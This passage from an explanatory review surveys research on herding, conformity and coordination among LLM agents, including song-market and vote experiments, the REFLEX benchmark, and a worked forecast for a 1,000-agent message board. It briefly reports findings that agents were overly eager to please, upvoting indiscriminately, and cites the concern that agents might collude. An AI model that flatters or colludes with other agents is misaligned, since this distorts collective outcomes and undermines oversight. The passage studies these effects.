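In the Gemma worlds with sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices almost completely determined the ranking, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered. The high figures for GPT-5 are weaker evidence of imitation. Even without counts, agents' tastes were more concentrated than people's (a Gini coefficient of 0.446, compared with 0.187 for people), so the first 30 agents' choices would better predict those of the next 690 even without imitation.

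### Whether a false start gets corrected

Human markets tended to recover from misleading starts. Hashemi and colleagues split the choices in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. The later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Some of the agents' worlds moved closer to it and others moved further away, and under strong influence the average change was near zero.

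People don't always recover fully from a false popularity ranking. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to the Music Lab with 12,207 participants, showed people an inverted ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although Hashemi and colleagues note that the most appealing songs eventually recovered. The agents' failure to correct themselves is harder to interpret for GPT-5, whose results already matched the independent world well and had less room to improve, than for Gemma, whose results had plenty of room. Agents might also show some correction in longer runs.

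The human and agent studies differed in ways that could affect these comparisons. People heard the music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded songs for themselves, whereas agents read lyrics, had to pick exactly four songs and decided whether to recommend them to others. Popularity is a more sensible guide when choosing for other people. Average divergence under strong influence also depended on how many sets of lyrics agents could read, falling from 1.19 with four to 0.75 with 12. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark, and say that only a matched human study could rule out the design as the cause.

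*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also argues that, in tests of this kind, a prompt listing how many others chose each option looks so much like a textbook experiment that models recognise it and give the answer the researcher seems to want. When its agents held a round-table discussion instead, herding shrank and in some setups vanished. The agents in the song market also saw explicit counts, so recognition may have contributed to their results. But forums display vote counts beside every post, so the market resembles what an agent would meet online in this respect.

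### Predicting an effect and producing it

Hashemi and colleagues examined one experiment in depth, while *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) covered 30 and tested only whether agents reproduced the direction of each human result. Its benchmark, REFLEX, tests every model in two ways. In the prediction test, the model reads about an experiment and predicts whether the researchers' change raised or lowered the outcome. In the simulation test, agents running on the same model take part in a small version of the experiment, with and without the change, and the software compares the average outcomes.

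Both tests use the net directional score:

score = share of runs in the human direction − share of runs in the opposite direction

Runs that show no difference count as neither a match nor a reversal. A model that always matches the human direction scores 1, one that always reverses it scores −1, and one that picks a direction at random averages 0.

GLM-5.3 did best of the eight models. Its predictions were right in 92.0 percent of cases and wrong in 7.3 percent, for a score of 0.847. Its agents moved in the human direction in 66.0 percent of runs and the opposite direction in 20.7 percent, for a score of 0.453. The other seven models also predicted effects better than they produced them, with simulation scores between 0.140 and 0.307.

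The prediction scores may overstate the models' ability to predict human behaviour. In 27 of the 30 experiments, the human result was an increase. If the questions listed the conditions in the same order as the benchmark does, a model that always answered "increase" would score 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Only GLM-5.3 scored higher. The experiments are also famous, so the models may have memorised the published findings, the same problem that arose in the dispute over the naming game.

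The simulation scores may understate what agents can do, because REFLEX counts a difference of any size, and in a group of eight agents chance alone can decide its direction. The 40 runs of REFLEX's small, eight-agent version of the Music Lab (five for each model) split evenly between the human direction and the opposite one. Yet visible counts changed the results for all 13 models that Hashemi and colleagues tested in worlds of 720 agents.

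Zheng and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's simulation score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 when they made small changes to the wording of the instruction that tells agents to play their roles. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the model's prediction and simulation scores.

### Twelve readers who always upvote

One of the 30, which the simulator OASIS also borrowed, is an experiment that planted the first votes on comments. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran it on a site they could not name. MIT News described the site as similar to Reddit and said the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. A planted upvote made the next reader more likely to upvote and raised the comment's final rating by 25 percent on average. A planted downvote attracted more downvotes but also corrective upvotes from other readers, and the two effects cancelled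 out.

The same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes after seeing an upvote, so at least part of its effect came from a change of opinion. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that the upvote worked by attracting a different kind of voter.

The effect varies even among people. MIT News reported herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) found that a planted upvote raised the final rating of posts by 11 percent but had no effect on comments, while a planted downvote lowered the final rating of comments by 37 percent. REFLEX takes the direction of each effect from a single study, and the 2016 findings on comments conflict with the study it uses here.

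In the REFLEX version, twelve simulated readers see a comment about extending library hours during exams. They arrive one after another, see the current score, and upvote, downvote or abstain. The comment starts at 0, +1 or −1. When asked, the model correctly predicted the human result, that an initial upvote would bring more upvotes. But its simulated readers upvoted every time, whatever the starting score, so the final scores of 12, 13 and 11 differed only by the planted vote. Across all eight models, 30 of 40 runs showed no effect of the initial upvote, and the other ten split evenly.

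Zheng and colleagues suggest that training made the models too eager to please. The almost entirely positive votes on Moltbook are consistent with this, but testing it would require base models, which REFLEX did not include. The choice of comment may also explain the result. Longer library hours are hard to object to, and if all twelve readers upvote anyway, an early vote can't add any upvotes. A comment that divided the agents would have been a better test.

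Agents in the song market followed popularity closely, so this result does not show that agents ignore popularity in general. A REFLEX reader can upvote without giving anything up, whereas an agent in the song market could read only four of 48 songs and needed some way to choose. Popularity may therefore affect which posts agents read much more than how they vote on them.

### From belief to action, and from actions to outcomes

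Zheng and colleagues offer two reasons why a model might predict a human result but fail to produce it. The first is that agents may share people's beliefs but act on them differently. Suppose people cooperate only if they think it pays, and a rule change raises the share who think so from a quarter to three-quarters. Cooperation then rises by 50 percentage points. Agents could hold the same beliefs but cooperate regardless, because post-training has made them helpful, and the rule change would have no effect on them. The twelve readers fit this description.

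The other reason is that agents may take each action as often as people do but combine their actions differently. In another of the paper's examples, two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first player always repeats its choice. The second player does too, unless it can see the first player's choice, in which case a person copies that choice and the model picks the opposite.

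| Second player | How often it picks 1 | Players match when the choice is hidden | Players match when the choice is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Half the time | 50% | 100% |
| Model | Half the time | 50% | 0% |

The model's players each pick 1 as often as human players do, but showing the choice helps people coordinate and makes coordination impossible for the model's pair. Comparing only how often each player picks 1 would miss this difference.

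These examples show that both failures can happen, but not that they caused the low scores. Both contributed to the result in a test of how behaviour spreads through networks. Among people, a behaviour spread further in a clustered network than in a random one. Contacts overlap in a clustered network, so a person may hear about the behaviour from several of them. REFLEX repeated this test with 16 agents, each with four contacts. In one run, half of the agents that heard about the behaviour adopted it in both networks, so overlapping contacts did not make adoption more likely. In the clustered network, the early adopters were also close together, and the four agents linking them to the rest declined, so only eight of the 14 other agents heard about the behaviour. All 14 heard about it in the random network. Four agents adopted it in the clustered network and seven in the random one, the reverse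 of the human result. Three of the five runs with that model gave this reversed result.

If errors build up from one step to the next, experiments with more steps between the change and the outcome should be harder to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues found this trend, but they coded the number of steps by hand and had only 30 experiments. The vote test scored zero despite being in the category with the fewest steps. In a public goods game, letting players punish one another raised contributions in 36 of 40 runs, as it does among people. That result may depend on the models, because fines had the opposite effect with some of the smaller models Bin Tareaf tested.

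### A warning that keeps everyone on the crowded road

Agents can also crowd together without following anyone. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, published in September, had groups choose repeatedly between two identical roads. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip lasts:

20 + 80 × n/N minutes

Each day, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads. An even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents received only a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road and might congest it. With the warning, about 96 percent of the agents ended up on the same road day after day, for all 100 rounds, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47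 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but the agents rarely did.

The agents all made the same choice, as in herding, but apparently because each one expected the others to move to the empty road and stayed put to avoid them. They all ran on one model and read the same warning, so they all stayed put, and the predicted rush never came.

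Given the same warning, six groups of 20 people averaged 61.8 minutes per trip, about what they would have averaged if each person had chosen a road by coin toss. Agent groups of that size averaged 96 minutes. On average, people took the recommended road half the time, but some nearly always took it and others seldom did. Among the agents, 98 of 100 took it on fewer than a tenth of the days. The comparison isn't perfect, because people earned a bonus for short trips and the agents were prompted to consider how others might react.

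Trips were shorter when the agents received different information. When 5 agents in a group of 20 received the tip and warning and the other 15 got only the previous day's travel times, the typical trip took 65 minutes. It took 71 minutes when all 20 got the times and 95 when all 20 got the warning.

The warning also made agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to avoid the recommended road, but it added only three to five minutes to their trips. Reasoning reduced the crowding for GPT-5.4 mini, but agents running on the newer GPT-6 Luna kept choosing the same road when they reasoned, even without the warning. Step-by-step reasoning was associated with less herding in the song market, but here it can apparently lead every copy of a model to the same wrong conclusion.

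In mixed groups, people learned to take the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80.

### Sixteen identical first guesses

A shared starting point caused a different problem in a search task. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, July 2026) repeated an experiment that Mason and Watts ran on people in 2012. Sixteen players look for high payoffs on a hidden map of 101 by 101 cells. In each of 15 rounds, every player picks a cell, learns its payoff and sees what three neighbours in a network have found. Human groups earned more in networks where information had fewer steps to travel.

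The agents, running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, began in the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. When all sixteen players test the same cell, they have no new information to share, and the shape of the network made no reliable difference to their earnings. The researchers then added one sentence instructing agents to choose their first cell at random. Average payoffs rose by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks, and networks with shorter paths between players now did better, as they had among people.

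He and colleagues also report that agents copied more than people: 77 percent of the time, or 86 percent after a random start, compared with 54 percent for people. They counted a guess as copying if it fell within three cells of a neighbour's previous guess. But a statistical search program with no instruction to imitate scored about 75 percent on this measure, because it used its neighbours' results and arrived at the same peak. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), while the link was much weaker for agents with the default start (0.25), which is better evidence that the agents copied poorly. The study tested one model with one prompt, and the human groups searched different maps.

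### What happens to the learned-norm explanation

Agents responded more strongly than people to popularity in the song market, did not show the human response to an early upvote and, in the network test, showed the opposite effect of clustering from the one seen in people. These results count against the simplest version of the learned-norm explanation, that agents will act like people wherever training has taught them how people act.

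Ignorance of human behaviour does not fully explain this. As a check on REFLEX, Zheng and colleagues had GLM-5.3 write fixed decision rules for the participants in all 30 experiments. Simple programs that followed these rules scored 0.853, compared with 0.453 when GLM-5.3 played the participants itself. When it wrote the rules, the model had full information about how each simulation worked, which the agents lacked. But adding the model's own predictions to the agents' prompts raised their score only to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance.

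Lack of variety among the agents could explain some of the overshooting. Suppose 55 percent of people in some situation would follow the crowd, and a model has learned this correctly. If each agent does what most people would do, 100 percent of the agents follow the crowd. Post-training makes this more likely because it narrows the range of answers a model gives.

The experiments are a harder test of voting and choosing than of writing, because forum text contains little evidence of how people decide to vote. A model can learn from research papers that early upvotes attract more upvotes, but a saved thread records at most the final score, not what each voter saw beforehand. Text also rarely records what people saw before choosing a song or a road. Threads do preserve both an insult and the reply to it, so a model trained on whole threads has examples of how people respond to each other.

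## What the record allows a forecaster to predict

Someone who runs a forum for agents can try to predict what the agents will do by looking at what people did on similar sites, building a simulation, or running a pilot with the actual agents. The best method depends on what they want to predict.

| Forecast | Example | Best guide |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of activity | A few posts will get most of the comments | Human data and simple simulations |
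| Direction of an effect | Showing vote counts will make choices more alike | A pilot, with human experiments as a first guess |
| Size of an effect | Showing vote counts will double the top post's share of votes | A pilot |
| Which item wins | Most agents will write "R4", not "#4" | A simulation built on measurements from a pilot |

Human data are most useful for predicting how agents' activity is spread across posts and over time, because many different processes produce the same patterns. On Moltbook, as on Reddit, comments were concentrated on a few posts and mostly stopped within a day. But a forecast based on Reddit would have wrongly predicted chains of replies, because Moltbook's agents seldom answered comments.

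Human experiments are a weaker guide to direction, since agents in the REFLEX tests often failed to reproduce the direction of human results. Results also depend on the setting. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an agent and had the agents share resources. Agents that shared a budget did better with an appointed team leader and clearly stated priorities. Agents placing group food orders did better when they were stopped from ordering until they had read their messages. A pilot therefore has to resemble the setting it is meant to inform.

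Human figures are little use for predicting the size of an effect among agents. Models in the song market differed so much in how strongly they herded that no single factor converts human results into agent results. A model's quirks and early chance events can also influence which item wins. A single pilot shows only one possible outcome, so the forecaster needs many runs.

### Predicting which communities agents will join

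*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (June 2026) tested whether methods built for human users can predict agents' choices. It used nine weeks of Moltbook records to predict which submolts agents would post or comment in for the first time during the tenth week. The data covered 79,643 agents with at least five posts or comments. Nine methods each ranked the submolts that an agent had not yet used. The table shows the share of an agent's new submolts that six of the methods placed in their top ten. One of the six comes from a separate test of agents' descriptions.

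| Basis of the ranking | New submolts found |
|---|---|
| Submolts that share users with the agent's current ones | 2.4% |
| Overall popularity, with no personal information | 2.3% |
| A profile learned from the agent's past activity | 1.5% |
| What similar agents use | 1.5% |
| Similarity to the agent's own posts | 0.6% |
| The agent's public description | 0.1% |

The difference between the top two methods could easily be due to chance. Predictions based on a profile of each agent were less accurate than recommending popular submolts to everyone, even for agents with long records. For agents with at least 100 posts and comments, the learned profile found 0.2 percent of new submolts, compared with 0.8 percent for the method based on shared users.

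Predictions about people usually get worse as the data age, but here a gap of up to four weeks between the training data and the test made no clear difference. The test included only agents active in both periods, though, and their number fell from 4,677 with a one-week gap to 1,895 with a four-week gap. The remaining agents may have been the ones that ran the same routine every day.

Weighting activity by karma raised the popularity method's score from 2.3 to 5.3 percent, possibly because it reduces the influence of spam that nobody upvoted.

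Agents may have preferences that this test did not detect. It left out submolts that an agent already used, so it could not measure loyalty to a favourite community. The average agent had used only about two submolts, so any method had little data to learn from. The researchers also had no record of what agents saw, and popular submolts may have attracted newcomers because the feed showed them more often. They did not run the same test on Reddit users. For now, a forecaster should consider what the platform shows agents before considering their individual profiles.

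### How large a group can agree

*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) tests how large a group can grow before its agents stop reaching agreement. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, such as k or z. The software picks one agent at a time, shows it every other agent's current choice, and has it choose again. The agents have no memory and no reward for agreeing. The software also swaps the option names at random so that a preference for one name can't decide the outcome.

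An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the details for ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, one formula fitted the probability that an agent picks the first option:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's share minus the second's, so it runs from −1 to +1. The tanh function is S-shaped, and β, the "majority force", sets its steepness. Suppose 60 percent of agents hold the first option, so m is 0.2. With a β of 1, the next agent picks that option about 60 percent of the time, and the split stays roughly the same. With a β of 3.5, the next agent picks it 80 percent of the time, and the majority grows.

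Below a majority force (β) of 1, no lasting majority forms. For all N agents to agree within a reasonable time, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. β generally fell as groups grew, so most models had a maximum group size for agreement, about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. In one simulation, groups that failed to agree split up by the option each agent favoured and tried again. A group of 150 Llama agents kept splitting until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

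The comparison with people is loose because no people took part in the experiment. It relies instead on Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. A thousand people who could see everyone's current choice might also settle on one letter. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the choices also had no correct answers or practical consequences. The limits are most useful for forecasting systems in which agents see a full list of current choices.

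### When the group goes against its members' leaning

Agents usually have some preference between real opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the design with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, mostly in groups of 50. They added a term h for the agents' leaning, which is positive if they favour the first opinion:

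P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If β is above 1, a group can become stuck on the opinion its agents lean against, provided that the leaning is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For a β of 3, the limit on h is about 0.43. With an h of 0.2, well below that limit, an agent that sees an even split picks the favoured opinion 77 percent of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the other opinion, about 99 percent of the group will keep that opinion.

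Groups running on Gemma 3 27B got stuck in this way. From an even start, they always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90 percent of agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group ended with it. Gemma groups always moved towards "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender pair. The researchers estimate that groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60 percent with a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini.

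Agents that never change their opinion can have a lasting effect on a group after they leave, but they don't always. When researchers added 35 of them to a group of 50, the group switched sides on the gender pair and did not switch back after the researchers removed them. On energy, a group returned to its original view after the researchers had added and removed 225 such agents.

"Misalignment" here means only that a group ends up with the opinion its agents lean against. This need not be harmful, since one of the choices was between pizza and pasta. The researchers also estimated that leaning from choices agents made while seeing others' opinions, not from agents questioned alone. The prompt gave agents no arguments and did not show them their own previous opinion, so they had little besides the majority on which to base a choice. Agents that have to give reasons might conform less.

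### A forecast for 1,000 agents

Suppose a company is about to connect 1,000 agents to a shared message board. Each agent will read the earlier messages and then post one of its own, as either a list (format A) or a paragraph (format B). The company wants to know how common format A will be.

The first step is a pilot with the actual model and instructions. The company shows agents boards with different mixtures of the two formats and records which one they use. Imagine that they choose A 17 percent of the time when every visible message uses B, 53 percent when the board is evenly mixed, and 89 percent when every message uses A. These made-up results lie on a straight line, so the copying equation from the wiki study fits them. It can also take this form:

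P(A) = (1 − c)p + cr

Here r is the visible share of A, c is the copying rate and p is how often the agent chooses A out of its own habit. The copying rate is the slope of the line, 0.89 − 0.17 = 0.72, and p is 0.17 / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.6. In effect, an agent copies a random earlier message 72 percent of the time and otherwise follows its own habit, choosing A in about 60 percent of those cases.

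The second step is to simulate many parallel populations. In each one, the first agent picks A with a probability of 0.6, every later agent follows the formula, and the program records the final share. The average is 60 percent, but individual populations differ because later agents copy whatever the first few happened to choose. For this simple rule, the spread can also be calculated directly:

V(n + 1) = V(n) × (1 + 2c/n) + p(1 − p), starting from V(1) = p(1 − p)

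V(n) is the variance between populations in the number of A messages after n messages. After 1,000 messages, the share of A has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A's share should therefore fall between about 42 and 78 percent in nine populations out of ten, and A has roughly a four in five chance of being the more common format.

That range assumes that the pilot measured the copying rate exactly. If the rate could be between 0.6 and 0.85, the standard deviation could be between 6 and 22 points. Each simulated population should therefore draw its own copying rate from within the pilot's margin of error, which widens the range. The company should also run perhaps ten full populations with real agents, which would take 10,000 messages. If several of the results fall outside the range, the formula leaves something out.

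### What would change the forecast

The same method shows how much depends on details that a forecaster might overlook. All the ranges are approximate.

| Situation | Average share of A | Range for nine populations in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 60% | 42–78% |
| Different model, habit of 40% A | 40% | 22–58% |
| Different model, copying rate of 0.91 | 60% | Almost anything |
| Feed hides other agents' messages | 60% | 57–63% |
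| Feed shows only the latest 20 messages | 60% | 51–69% |
| Ten posts per agent, no memory | 60% | 50–70% |
| Ten posts per agent, each repeating its first format | 60% | 42–78% |
| First ten messages all use B | 43% | 34–52% |

The copying rate of 0.91 is the wiki agents' average for newly coined terms. At that rate, A's expected final share is 82 percent if the first message uses A and 27 percent if it uses B.

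Agents that post repeatedly without memory drift back towards their usual format. If they remember the format they used first and stick to it, the first round determines the result, including anything that happened in it by chance.

Feed order can matter even when the messages stay the same. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work in which changing the order of the interacting agents substantially altered the group's decisions, even with identical models and prompts. Agents respond to the mixture they see rather than the mixture that exists, so a few accounts that post constantly, or that the ranking program favours, can have the influence of a much larger group.

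The straight line is also an assumption. If the pilot produced a steep S-shaped curve, as in the majority-force experiments, and agents could keep changing format, most populations would end up almost entirely on one of the two formats. The forecast should then give the chance of each outcome, because an average of 60 percent would describe hardly any real population.

### Why testing one agent isn't enough

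If the company had tested a single agent with an empty board, it would have learned only that the agent picks A 60 percent of the time. That figure is the same for copying rates of 0, 0.72 and 0.91, but the resulting populations range from almost perfectly predictable to almost completely unpredictable.

A forecaster can't predict the effect of group size from a single agent either. Flint et al. simulated naming games using GPT-4o's measured responses to every possible memory. A single agent had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, groups of ten 72 percent, groups of 100 98 percent, and groups of 1,000 practically always. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single Qwen, Phi, GPT and Llama agents had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and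 "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT or Llama agents on "his".

The last result rules out using human data to predict which word wins, since all four models learned from human text. But it also shows that the winner can be predictable once someone has measured the model's responses and knows the group's size.

### The case for starting from human research

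Human social science is still a sensible place to start. It has decades of results on conformity, popularity and persuasion, and the models learned from text by and about the people it studied. It also provides experimental designs, such as the song market and the planted vote. On a public site where nobody knows which models the agents use, a forecaster may have nothing better. Predicting the human result in every REFLEX run with the best model would have been correct about three quarters of the time. This approach was less accurate with the other models, and it may be less accurate for less famous effects.

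In the University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo argues that research on agents needs sociology and social psychology as well as computer science. His own work also borrows from physics. Its formula for the majority force comes from the physics of magnets, yet it fits agents well.

### The case for studying agent groups directly

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that explaining what agents do requires both character and circumstances, drawing on an old dispute in psychology over which of the two explains human behaviour. An agent enters a group with knowledge and social habits from training, which correspond to character, and then adapts to its circumstances, the text in front of it. A study of the agent alone would miss this adaptation. Because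 the adaptation normally leaves the model's weights unchanged, a behaviour that appears in one group may vanish when the same agent joins another, so a study of one group can't show which behaviours will carry over to the next.

They also point out that, unlike with people, researchers can replay an interaction between agents with one prompt changed. Comparing the results comes close to showing what would otherwise have happened. They call for a "sociology of machines" that studies agents as a subject in their own right, though they borrow freely from human sociology to build it. Their position paper offers no rule for how to weigh training against context. The habit and the copying rate in the message-format forecast are crude measures of training and context, respectively.

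Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reach a similar conclusion, starting from concerns about safety. Developers test AI systems in isolation, but the systems will increasingly interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. Small changes to the agents or to the connections between them can transform a group's behaviour. Errors can also compound. If each of 50 agents in a chain has a 1 percent chance of garbling a message, about 40 percent of messages will arrive garbled, even though each agent would pass a test that allowed a 1 percent error rate.

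Later experiments support the concern. In all four environments Paliskara and colleagues tested, groups had worse outcomes when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Hammond and colleagues recommend checking how well simulations match real deployments. The message board needs the same check, because agents in a pilot have no owners changing their instructions.

A pilot is worth its cost wherever one is possible. Ten populations of 1,000 short messages are cheap for a company that is about to run the system anyway. A forecast based on human herding would have greatly underestimated herding by the average model in the song market, so human research is most useful for deciding what to pilot.

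### How long a forecast lasts

Most of the limits that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured are for models from 2023 and 2024, and one of their general findings may no longer hold. In their experiments, the majority force usually weakened as groups grew. When De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested three newer models in groups of up to 500, the force stayed level or rose slightly. The newer study also used real opinions and a different prompt, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the difference. It found that larger models tended to follow the majority more strongly than smaller ones from the same family.

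Better models won't necessarily make groups of agents behave better. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports this result for agents that compete for limited resources, such as charging slots.

A forecaster should therefore state the model version, the instructions, the feed rule and the date. The company with the message board could keep its test boards and show them to the agents again after every update. If the agents still choose A 17, 53 and 89 percent of the time, the copying rate and habit still hold. Otherwise, the company needs to run the simulation again. On a site like Moltbook, owners can change their agents' models and instructions without telling anyone, so a forecaster may not know when a forecast has gone out of date.
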